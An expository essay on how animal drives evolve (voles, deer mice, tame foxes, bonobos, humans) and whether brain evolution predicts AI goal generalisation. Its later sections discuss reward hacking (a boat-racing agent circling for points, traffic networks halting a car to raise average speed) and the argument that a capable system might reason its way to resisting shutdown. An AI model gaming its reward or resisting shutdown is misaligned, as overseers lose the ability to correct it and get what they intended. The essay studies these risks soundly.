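In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko use cell counts from mice to argue that drives evolve slowly. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there. The cortex and cerebellum have huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, which repeat with small variations from one area to the next. The hypothalamus and brainstem have fewer neurons but many more types, and most of their small nuclei have their own specialised cells.

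Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

T = cNᵏ

The proposed relationship is T = cN^k, where T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, and c and k are constants. In this proposal, k is below 1 in the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The proposal does not include specific values for k. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types if k were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2.

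Chen and Macosko's explanation is that the cortex uses a general method of learning, so similar circuits can process faces or music depending on the signals they receive. An inborn reflex or drive needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, so it requires specialised cells. They compare the circuits for reflexes and drives to business software, in which programmers must write separate code for each tax rule. They also apply the argument to AI design.

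The mouse hypothalamus has more cell types for its number of neurons than the mouse cortex does. The evidence for this is convincing, but it comes from one species, so it does not show how many types either region gains when a species evolves a larger brain. To find out, researchers would have to count cell types in the same region in many species, using the same methods.

HYPOMAP gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. The human hypothalamus is far larger than a mouse's, but Tadross and colleagues found only 1.3 times as many neuron clusters in it. If k were above 1 between species as well, the number of types should have grown faster than the number of neurons. The human atlas samples a much smaller fraction of the hypothalamus and may have missed rare types, so the result does not refute the power law. But it gives no reason to extend the law from mouse brain regions to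 differences between species.

Extending it to the hypothalamus would also create a problem for the claim about motivation. The hypothalamus grew during primate evolution, though less than the thalamus. If its cell types multiplied faster than its neurons, primates should have gained many new types of steering cell, and perhaps new drives. The claim would fit better with a hypothalamus that grew without gaining many cell types.

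We also cannot infer the number of drives from the number of cell types. The retina has dozens of types, many of which carry out a specific visual computation, and many brainstem neurons control actions such as breathing and swallowing. A region could gain several cell types that improve swallowing without changing what the animal wants.

Drives can also change without new cell types. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the relative strength of an animal's drives within its lifetime. Evolution could produce lasting differences in similar ways, by changing the number of cells of a type, which receptors they carry or how strongly they connect to other cells. So even if new cell types take millions of years to evolve, motivation could change much faster.

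## How quickly motivation changes between related species

Closely related species can have different motivations even though they share circuits and their brains have almost the same plan. Certain voles, deer mice, foxes and apes differ sharply from their nearest relatives in whom they bond with, care for or attack. In a few cases, researchers have traced part of the difference to a receptor, a gene or the number of cells of an existing type.

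### Prairie and montane voles

Prairie voles and montane voles are small North American rodents of the same genus. After mating, a male and female prairie vole usually form a pair bond. They share a nest, drive off strangers and raise the pups together. Montane voles mate promiscuously, and the males do not help raise the young. In a large laboratory cage, prairie voles spend more than half their time in close contact with one another, while montane voles spend less than 5%. Prairie voles are socially monogamous but not strictly sexually monogamous. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* notes that some females have young by males outside the pair.

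Insel and Shapiro (1992), in *Oxytocin receptor distribution reflects social organization in monogamous and polygamous voles*, found that oxytocin receptors are distributed differently in the brains of voles with different social lives. Prairie voles have denser receptors in regions that handle reward, including the nucleus accumbens, according to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*. Montane voles have denser receptors in regions such as the ventromedial hypothalamus and the lateral septum. Insel, Wang and Ferris (1994), in *Patterns of brain vasopressin receptor distribution associated with social organization*, found that the distribution of vasopressin receptors also differs markedly. Other receptors, including one for opioids, have almost the same distribution in both species.

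The same hormone can therefore have different effects. An injection of vasopressin into the brain makes a male prairie vole more aggressive towards intruders, but it makes a male montane vole groom himself. *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* describes how Lim and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to the ventral pallidum, a reward region, in male meadow voles. Meadow voles are normally promiscuous, but the treated males formed attachments. This is unusually good evidence that a small chemical change can redirect a social drive, because the rest of the brain stayed as it was.

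The difference between vole species does not show that one gene controls monogamy. Researchers had linked it to a repetitive stretch of DNA next to the vasopressin receptor gene, but Fink, Excoffier and Heckel (2006), in *Mammalian monogamy is not controlled by a single gene*, found the same stretch in many rodents that are not monogamous. *Vasopressin Proves Es-sense-tial* adds that nobody had yet found a receptor pattern that consistently separates monogamous species from others. Different lineages may have evolved similar social lives through different changes in the brain.

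Oxytocin also turned out to matter less than drug experiments had suggested. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of prairie vole gene-edited to lack a working oxytocin receptor. After a week of living with a mate, males and females from all three lines still preferred to huddle with their mate rather than a stranger. They also cared for their pups, though pups born to mutant mothers weighed less at weaning, perhaps because the mothers released less milk.

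The earlier drugs may also have acted on other receptors, or animals that grow up without the receptor may compensate for its absence. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, which rules out only the most obvious kind of compensation.

Robert Sanders, writing for the University of California, reports that the mutant voles took about twice as long as other voles to bond with a potential mate. They also took up to a week to prefer a familiar companion, which normal voles do after about 24 hours. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) found that when voles first met a potential mate, mutant females spent less time investigating the male than normal females did, while mutant males spent more time investigating the female than normal males did. Voles without the receptor still formed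 attachments, but its loss changed how quickly and how selectively they did so.

### Two species of deer mouse

Prairie and montane voles do not interbreed in the laboratory, so researchers cannot cross them to find the genes behind their differences. Two species of North American deer mice do interbreed, although their lineages separated about two million years ago. *Peromyscus polionotus* is monogamous, and fathers build nests, lick pups and huddle over them as much as mothers do. *Peromyscus maniculatus* is promiscuous, and fathers do little for their young.

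Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, first checked whether the mice learn parental care from their own parents. They gave newborn pups of each species to parents of the other and waited until the pups had young of their own. With two exceptions, both among *maniculatus* males, the adopted animals behaved like their own species rather than their adoptive parents. This check matters because some large differences between wild populations are not inherited. For example, island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports that the difference had no heritable component when researchers raised their offspring in the same laboratory.

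The team then crossed the two species and bred the hybrids with one another. Each of the 769 second-generation mice carried its own mixture of the two genomes, so the researchers could look for stretches of DNA associated with better or worse parenting. They found 12, eight of which had different effects in males and females, so evolution can make fathers more attentive without changing mothers to the same extent. Some stretches affected several kinds of care, while others affected only nest building.

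The stretch of DNA with the strongest effect contains the vasopressin gene, which is 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of the promiscuous species. When the researchers injected vasopressin into the brains of monogamous parents, the parents built poorer nests but licked, huddled with and retrieved their pups as before. In house mice, silencing one group of vasopressin neurons increased nest building, and activating the same neurons reduced it. Evolution can evidently change one part of parental care without changing the others, although Panksepp treated it as one system, CARE.

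In *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025) sorted 52,121 neurons from the two species into 53 clusters to look for the cells involved. Only four clusters differed in abundance between the species. Vasopressin neurons were about 1.6 times as common in the promiscuous species, and each produced about 1.8 times as much vasopressin RNA. Multiplying these ratios gives a 2.9-fold difference, close to the one Bendesky and colleagues had measured in the whole hypothalamus.

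A group of galanin neurons was 1.6 times as common in the monogamous species. This fits the evidence that galanin neurons drive parental care in house mice. But oxytocin neurons were more common in the promiscuous species, although their role in bonding would suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues think this could be a by-product, because oxytocin and vasopressin neurons develop from the same precursor cells. They also caution that some of the differences may be unrelated to parenting, because the preoptic area regulates sleep and body temperature too.

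The two deer mouse species seem to have evolved very different family lives largely by changing the number and activity of cells they already shared, which is a problem for the argument in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that drives evolve slowly.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Strong selection can work much faster than this. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in 1999. An experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, repeated the test every month, and scored the fox at about seven or eight months. The team typically bred only the tamest 4–5% of males and 20% of females. They gave the foxes no training and only limited contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

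By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These "elite" foxes, as the team called them, made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time of Trut's report. The tame foxes still developed fear of unfamiliar things, but at nine weeks or later instead of about six. Their stress hormone levels had also fallen. From 1970 the team bred a second line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer.

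The experiment became famous for side effects such as floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur. Many biologists took these as evidence that selecting for tameness produces a "domestication syndrome". In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this, tracing the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. They found that some of the supposed side effects already existed there. The experiment therefore did not start with wild foxes, and breeders may already have favoured calmer animals for decades.

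This is a serious objection to the domestication syndrome, and it means one cannot date the whole change from 1959. It weakens the result about motivation much less, because ordinary farm foxes had the same Canadian ancestry and did not become friendly, so that ancestry cannot explain why the selected line did.

In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned 30 fox brains from the tame, aggressive and ordinary lines. The tame and aggressive lines had been bred for opposite responses to people, but both had more grey matter than ordinary foxes in many of the same regions, including the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. Someone who had only these volumes might have inferred that the two lines had similar temperaments.

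### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives, split from each other between about one and two million years ago. Both species live in groups with many males and females. In a 2014 review, Michael Wilson and colleagues counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees across 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos across four. At the chimpanzees' average per community, four communities would have had about 34 killings.

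Bonobos also tolerate one another better around food than chimpanzees do. In a 2007 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, two apes had to pull a rope together to bring a tray of food within reach. The two species did about equally well when the food lay in separate piles, but bonobos cooperated more often when one ape could easily take all of it.

Bonobos are gentler than chimpanzees only in some respects. Maud Mouginot and colleagues followed males of both species in the wild and reported in 2024 that male bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive encounters with other males as male chimpanzees did. Male chimpanzees more often attacked in groups and more often attacked females. Fighting alone is less dangerous than attacking in groups, so bonobos can fight more often and still kill less. Female bonobos also band together against males, and a male may leave females alone because he expects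 retaliation. Some of the difference between the species may therefore come from their social circumstances rather than inherited temperament.

Bonobo and chimpanzee brains differ in ways that could contribute to the differences in their behaviour. James Rilling and colleagues reported in 2012 that bonobos have more grey matter in part of the right amygdala and a larger pathway between the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex. In 2016 Cheryl Stimpson and colleagues found that the bonobo amygdala has more than twice the density of serotonin fibres found in chimpanzees. Serotonin affects aggression in many animals. But both studies compared small numbers of captive apes, and nobody can ethically alter these fibres in an ape to see whether its behaviour changes.

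### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham suggested in 2012 that natural selection had made bonobos less aggressive, much as selective breeding had tamed Belyaev's foxes. They proposed that more reliable food let female bonobos stay together, and that aggressive males lost their advantage. Hare and Wrangham have since applied this idea, known as self-domestication, to humans.

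Wrangham's version depends on separating two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult. Planned aggression, which he calls proactive, is a deliberate attack, such as an ambush, to achieve a goal. The distinction resembles the one Panksepp found in rats between angry attack and quiet biting, although a rat that bites a mouse is hunting rather than settling a dispute. Wrangham argues that humans have unusually little reactive aggression but a great deal of planned aggression. In 2006 he and two colleagues compared chimpanzees with people in small-scale societies. The two groups killed at similar rates, but chimpanzees had non-lethal fights between a hundred and a thousand times as often.

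He proposes that planned aggression reduced reactive aggression. Once people could use language to conspire, the men in a group could agree to kill a bully, and over thousands of generations the most hot-tempered men left fewer children. Hare puts more weight on the advantages of friendliness, such as finding partners and learning from more people.

Much of the physical evidence comes from skulls. Human faces became shorter and brow ridges smaller, as might be expected if humans resembled domesticated animals. But diet and the changing shape of the braincase could also have altered the face, and doubts about the foxes' floppy ears weaken the case for using physical traits as a sign of tameness.

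Another possible explanation for human restraint is that people get just as angry as chimpanzees but control themselves better. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species on tasks in which an animal had to resist an obvious but wrong way to get food, and species with larger brains did better. Human toddlers hit and bite more than older children do, which also suggests that people learn restraint. On this account the cortex grew while the aggressive drive stayed the same, whereas Wrangham argues that the drive itself weakened. Hare thinks that both happened. Researchers cannot yet separate these accounts because they have no way to measure how easily the human attack circuit becomes active before the cortex intervenes.

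### Helping and sharing

In 2005 the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues proposed that humans also gained a special motivation to share goals and experiences with others. A one-year-old will point at a passing dog just so that someone else looks at it too. Apes rarely point, and when captive apes do, they usually want something.

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether human infants and three young chimpanzees would help an adult who dropped a clothes peg or tried to open a cupboard with full hands. The adult offered no reward. Of 24 infants aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once. The three chimpanzees also helped, but only when the adult was reaching for something. In a 2005 experiment by Joan Silk and colleagues, chimpanzees could pull one handle to feed only themselves or another to feed a companion as well. The generous option required no sacrifice,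 but they were no more likely to choose it when a companion was there to benefit.

Later experiments made the contrast less stark. In 2011, Victoria Horner and colleagues found that chimpanzees choosing between coloured tokens favoured the one that also fed a partner. Some human generosity, meanwhile, is learned from the surrounding culture. Bailey House and colleagues reported in 2013 that young children from six societies behaved alike when sharing left them with less, then diverged in middle childhood towards the habits of the adults around them. The early similarity means that part of human generosity could also be inherited.

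Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including children. Food sat on a board out of reach. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but could not get any while holding the handle. The best predictor of how much a species helped was how much its members other than the mother care for infants. Humans fitted this trend, as did marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings carry the young. Chimpanzees helped very little.

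This result suggests that readiness to help evolved with shared childcare and can evolve in a small brain. However, marmosets and tamarins belong to one family and probably inherited their habits from a common ancestor, so the 15 species provide fewer than 15 independent cases. A single group may also not represent its species. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found in 2021 that neighbouring groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary differed in how generously they provided juice for others.

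### What "largely unchanged" can mean

In all these comparisons, related species share the same kinds of drive. Both deer mouse species build nests and lick pups, and tame foxes still feel, or at least show, fear. The drives differ in how strong they are, what triggers them and whom they are directed at. These differences took a few generations to appear in the foxes and at most two million years in the deer mice. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated at least six million years ago, so human drives had ample time to change in the same ways.

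The claim that evolution "left motivation largely unchanged" is therefore plausible for a list of drives, but unreliable as a guide to behaviour. Chimpanzees and bonobos would have the same seven systems on Panksepp's list, but no one could work out from the list which species kills its neighbours. Matching cell types in the human and mouse hypothalamus are not enough to show that motivation stayed the same either, since the two deer mouse species match far more closely and still differ in whether fathers look after their young.

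Fast change in other animals does not prove fast change in humans. Belyaev's selection was far harsher than most natural selection. A drive like thirst also does much the same job in every mammal, so selection would rarely favor changing it. Social drives are the most likely to have changed, because the best way to treat a mate, an infant or a stranger depends on how a species lives.

Even the list of drives may be incomplete. A prairie vole's attachment to one adult could be an old drive with a new target, since young mammals of many species already cry for their mothers, but it could equally be called a new drive. The motive to share experiences that Tomasello describes is similarly ambiguous. If it grew out of CARE or PLAY, humans have the old drives in altered form, but if it is new, even the modest version of the claim is wrong. No experiment has traced this motive to a particular circuit,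 so for now the choice depends on how broadly one defines a drive.

### Did new motives help the brain to grow?

A change in motives may have come before the advance in cognition, although the claim treats motivation as unchanged. Large brains use a lot of energy, and a mother with a large-brained infant has to feed herself and the infant for years. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argued in 2012 that our ancestors could evolve bigger brains because other group members helped to feed mothers and children. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy had already suggested that shared childcare began early in our genus, before brains reached their modern size. If they are right, the cortex was able to grow as it did partly because people had become more willing to help.

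Changed motives can also make existing abilities more useful. Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that untrained pups from the tame fox line followed a person's pointing finger to hidden food as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary fox pups. The tame foxes had not been bred for intelligence, and may simply have been calm enough to pay attention. Motivation may also help explain how children differ from chimpanzees. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 105 two-year-olds and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. An early interest in other people could produce that pattern, although having a human run the tests may have favoured the children.

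Wrangham dates human self-domestication to roughly the last 300,000 years, when brains were already close to their present size. A decline in hot-tempered aggression that recent could have helped culture accumulate, but it could not have caused most of the brain's growth. Shared childcare could be old enough to have done so, but fossils give only indirect evidence of who looked after whom.

Marmosets are the obvious counterexample, because they share childcare and readily help one another but have very small brains. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik reply that shared childcare would have had larger effects in an ape, which already had a big brain and a long childhood. Their reply is reasonable but hard to test, because humans are the only great apes that raise their young this way.

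## Arguments from brain evolution to AI systems

Several writers have used the evolution of the human brain to predict how AI systems will behave as they become more capable. Combined, their arguments run like this:

1. Evolution made our ancestors much more capable in a short time, largely by enlarging a general-purpose learner.
2. Their inborn drives changed far more slowly.
3. Training may do the same to AI systems, improving their abilities faster than their goals.
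4. So an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than the goals its developers intended.

Different writers defend different steps. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for the conclusion from the behaviour of modern humans and say little about the brain itself. Fei Chen and Evan Macosko support the first two steps with counts of brain cell types, but they are more interested in what AI models lack. An essay in Asterisk is more hopeful. It uses the same division of the brain to explain how old drives might keep control of a powerful learner.

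### Genetic fitness and condoms

Soares (2022) argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI system's capabilities will generalise better than its alignment, the match between its goals and those its developers intended. He compared training with natural selection, which favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success at passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

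Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Modern humans have the concept, but they did not start eating and mating to maximise their genetic fitness, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that animals could not have evolved to pursue fitness directly, because no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. They ​evolved drives for things that usually increased their fitness instead.

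Soares expects an AI system's abilities to spread to new tasks because the same habits of accurate thinking help with almost any task. Humans, for example, reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He sees nothing comparable that would pull a system's goals towards the intended ones. Better reasoning could also undo some of the training. A system with almost any goal will achieve more if it stays switched on, so one trained to accept shutdown might work out that it has a reason to resist. Soares calls the point at which a system starts working well far outside its training a "sharp left turn".

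He and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* calls their comparison with evolution the main argument of the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For".

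If natural selection counts as a kind of training, condom use is a good counterexample to the idea that a trained system must want whatever its training rewarded. But one counterexample doesn't show how often trained systems come to want something else, or whether they would under a different kind of training.

Soares also doubts that good behaviour in present systems is much evidence against his view. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of genetic fitness. Likewise, a language model that answers moral questions well might still have the wrong goals. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt his view now may see nothing that changes their minds until it is too late.

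### A learner without a full set of drives

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko suggest that AI developers have been scaling up something like the cortex without building anything like the hypothalamus. Developers bring in people's judgements through RLHF only after the network has done most of its learning.

A brain has many drives that can oppose one another. Hunger may draw an animal towards food while fear keeps it away. Chen and Macosko think that AI may be hard to align partly because it lacks such a detailed set of objectives. They add that RLHF can lower a model's scores on some tests even while people rate it as safer and more useful. This is evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show whether the resulting goals will hold up in new situations.

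Their own examples also make a richer set of drives look less promising as a remedy. Humans have many drives and still overeat refined sugar and become addicted to drugs. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the animals keep to their old schedule and miss the best food. Having several competing drives might stop an animal from pursuing one thing at the expense of everything else, but all of those drives can be poorly suited to an environment that has changed.

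Chen and Macosko compare these cases to an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more points than finishing the race. Its designers had wanted it to race, but they had trained it to maximize its score.

### How old drives might control new ideas

The Asterisk essay raises the question of how a hypothalamus can influence a person who is thinking about things the hypothalamus cannot recognise. For example, a scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. Her inborn circuits have no concept of a colleague or a mistake, and evolution could not have specified in advance which of her neurons would come to represent them.

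Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain both the essay and Chen and Macosko adopt, proposes that other circuits make the connection. He calls them Thought Assessors and expects to find them mainly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from activity in the learning subsystem. For example, a baby laughs when someone tickles her because she senses a little danger but is basically safe. As she grows up, a Thought Assessor could learn to recognize the same mixture in more abstract situations, so that a joke eventually makes her laugh through the same circuit.

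According to the essay, the details of this theory are far from proven. Songbirds provide some support for the general idea. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises until its own version matches. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song, so the reward signal depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits stop correcting its song.

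If Byrnes is right about humans, learned motives stay connected to inborn ones because the inborn circuits keep taking part in learning. This could help in designing an AI system that learns continuously. But the essay concedes that if large language models can become generally intelligent without such a design, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

### One brain, two predictions

The human brain seems to support two opposite predictions about AI. The human cortex is far larger than any other primate's, yet people still eat when they are hungry, panic when they are short of air and comfort their children. If old drives can direct such a large cortex, an AI system's goals might also survive when developers make the system bigger. But people also use contraception and drink cola. If their drives no longer serve the functions that selection favoured them for, an AI system's goals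 might also stop serving its developers' purpose.

A drive can persist after a change in surroundings makes it less useful. The drive for sweet food once led people to ripe fruit, and people who drink cola are still following it.

To apply this to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to evolution, the genome and the drives. Soares and Yudkowsky's comparison implies one set of answers. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, prefers another:

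| In humans | Soares and Yudkowsky | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | The developers' design work |
| Genome | The model's weights | The training code, including the reward function |
| Inborn drives | Goals the model acquires in training | The reward function |
| Learning during life | Any learning after training | Training |
| Genetic fitness | The training reward | What the developers wanted |

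Soares and Yudkowsky compare genetic fitness to the reward in training. On this comparison, a model could earn a high reward throughout training without making reward its goal. It might instead acquire goals that correlated with reward, as hunger correlated with fitness. The survival of human drives would then be worrying, because it would suggest that a model could keep the wrong goals as it became more capable.

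Byrnes compares the drives to a reward function. Under this comparison, human hunger suggests that a larger learner will still learn to get whatever its reward function rewards. This is desirable if the reward captures what the developers want, but otherwise a more capable learner may find better ways to exploit it, like the boat that went round in circles.

Neither comparison fits a language model in ordinary use well. The reward function helped shape the model's weights but normally has no role after training ends, whereas human drives stay in the brain and keep influencing what people do and learn. The survival of human drives is therefore weak evidence that a model's goal will survive after its developers remove the reward and train the model on something else. However, a model with fixed weights may not need constant correction, because it is not acquiring new lasting motives.

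### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks people shouldn't look to human evolution for evidence about AI. His 2023 essay on the subject won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023).

Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so its species advances only through slow genetic change. By his rough estimate, a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. If one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers already put most of their computation into one long training run and keep the result,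 so Pope expects no similar jump from this cause.

He also denies that modern humans are an example of trained goals going wrong in a new environment. Each child learns her wants afresh from the world around her, rather than inheriting wants her ancestors learned on the savannah, though her inborn rewards are much the same as theirs. A child who loves ice cream learned to love it from her own experience. A trained model in an unfamiliar situation is a different case, because the same learner has moved from one setting to another.

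According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), evolution could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but AI developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. A model also learns about human values directly during training, whereas early humans knew nothing about genetic fitness.

Mowshowitz replies that the last part of human history must be some evidence about the risks of AI. He argues that if civilisation had instead advanced gradually over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their genetic fitness, anyone who saw that would have become less worried about AI. He therefore thinks the actual history should make us more worried.

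Pope's answer depends on how likely the human jump was in the first place. Let H be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps in ability, and let E be the jump that humans made. Bayes' rule says how much E should change the odds of H:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose someone is initially 30% confident in H, and H would make the human jump 99% likely. If the jump had only a 5% chance without H, seeing it should raise their confidence to 89%. But if culture made the jump 95% likely even without H, their confidence should rise only to 31%.

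With those last figures, Mowshowitz is right that a different history would have been informative, because the absence of a jump would have been five times as likely without H as with it. The jump itself is still weak evidence, since it was almost certain either way. The strength of Pope's objection therefore depends on how confident one is in his cultural explanation, and it is hard to be very confident when humans are the only case. A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison because it is the only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence, but nobody can tell from one example which of its features mattered.

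Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that if people in different environments end up wanting different things, an AI system's goals could also depend heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. Pope may be right that human goals are poor evidence about how a finished model generalises, but his own account gives developers a reason to check the goals of each new model.

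### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training and tries to rebuild the argument without it. He imagines a designer called Ev who made the first modern humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to have high genetic fitness, so she gave them a powerful learning brain and a set of drives. She tested them in the Africa of that time, found that they behaved as she wished, and left them alone.

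If Ev, evolution imagined as a designer, came back today, she would find people exploring imaginary worlds on a screen without leaving the house. Some would be taking drugs to suppress the hunger she had designed. Each of these people is a new learner with new experiences, but Ev chose the learning method and the rewards, and they still led to behaviour she had not expected. An AI developer who writes a reward function and tests it in a few environments could be in the same position.

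Jacob Cannell has argued that humans are a success for evolution because there are billions of us. Byrnes imagines evolution as a person, Ev, and points out that whether she should be pleased depends on what we imagine she wanted. If people replaced their DNA with some other molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, but she would be surprised either way. Developers of powerful AI have good reason to avoid surprises.

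Byrnes also thinks that Pope's account of human progress leaves out how people judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones they keep, rather than only passing ideas on. Mathematicians can spend a month in a locked building and come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. An AI system that could do all this would keep discovering options its developers had never tested, long after the first jump in ability, because it would keep changing its own situation.

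Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, because knowing what one wants is often easier than knowing how to get it. For example, a person who doesn't know how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one. If a model learns human preferences well, those preferences could guide it in situations where nobody yet knows what to do. Byrnes accepts that this would work for a model with a robust motive to follow those preferences, but he questions whether the motive would remain robust as the system's ideas and options changed.

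Ev also had fewer tools than AI developers do. She never supervised her humans or looked inside their brains. Byrnes takes this difference seriously, but he does not think tests before release can cover ideas a system has yet to have, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

His reply shows that the argument can hold for AI that keeps learning on its own while nobody corrects its rewards. In 2025 he wrote that publicly available models could not yet generate, judge and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his assessment may be out of date. Pope's objection still mostly holds for models that do not learn in this way.

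### Slow drives and adjustable rewards

The argument also assumes that human drives changed little because drives are hard to change. They may have stayed the same because they remained useful, as thirst has in every mammal. Belyaev's foxes became friendlier within a few generations under strong selection. So the stability of a drive in nature is poor evidence that an AI system's goals would be hard to change through training.

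Developers have more control than natural selection. They can deliberately change the reward function during training or before training the next model. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a closer comparison for this reason. Soares himself accepts that humans have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust the training.

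Breeding also has limits. Belyaev's team could select foxes only by how they behaved in the team's test. Two foxes might have reacted equally well for different reasons and then behaved differently elsewhere, but selection could not favour either one because the test could not distinguish them. AI developers face the same difficulty when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training.

### A prediction that an experiment could refute

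This difficulty leaves room for a narrow version of the argument. It does not require AI to make a sudden jump in ability or human drives to have stayed the same. It concerns models that share a training method, data and reward but differ in size, and it applies only where the training leaves the intended goal ambiguous:

*Larger models will be more capable in unfamiliar situations, but no more likely to pursue the intended goal when it conflicts with another goal that would have earned the same reward in training.*

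Suppose developers reward models for collecting ripe fruit in a game. In training, all ripe fruit is red and all red fruit is ripe, so a model could learn to look for either property. The developers first check that each model can distinguish ripeness from colour, so that they can rule out failures of perception as the cause of wrong choices. They then test the models on new levels, where some red fruit is unripe and some ripe fruit is green.

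A small model might reach a piece of fruit in 40% of the new levels and choose a ripe green one over an unripe red one in half of those. If a larger model reaches fruit in 90% of the levels, the prediction is that it will still choose the ripe one in about half of those, or fewer. The prediction is wrong if the larger model chooses the ripe fruit 85% of the time and this preference keeps growing with model size when the developers repeat the experiment with other pairs of goals.

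## Experiments on AI models of different sizes

The best-known experiments on model size don't test that prediction directly, because none meets all of its conditions. They still provide evidence on parts of the argument, especially whether a more capable learner does more damage when its reward is flawed.

### Flawed rewards and larger learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained networks in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for training and judged the results by a "true" reward that the networks never received. They also varied the number of weights in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

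In one traffic task, the true goal was mainly to keep commutes short, but the training reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

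As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size behaved quite differently. Tests on smaller networks would therefore have given little warning. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, which could also have reassured a developer.

Under the other four rewards, larger networks did no such harm. A flawed reward does less harm when the skills that earn it also serve the real goal. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks typically flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints.

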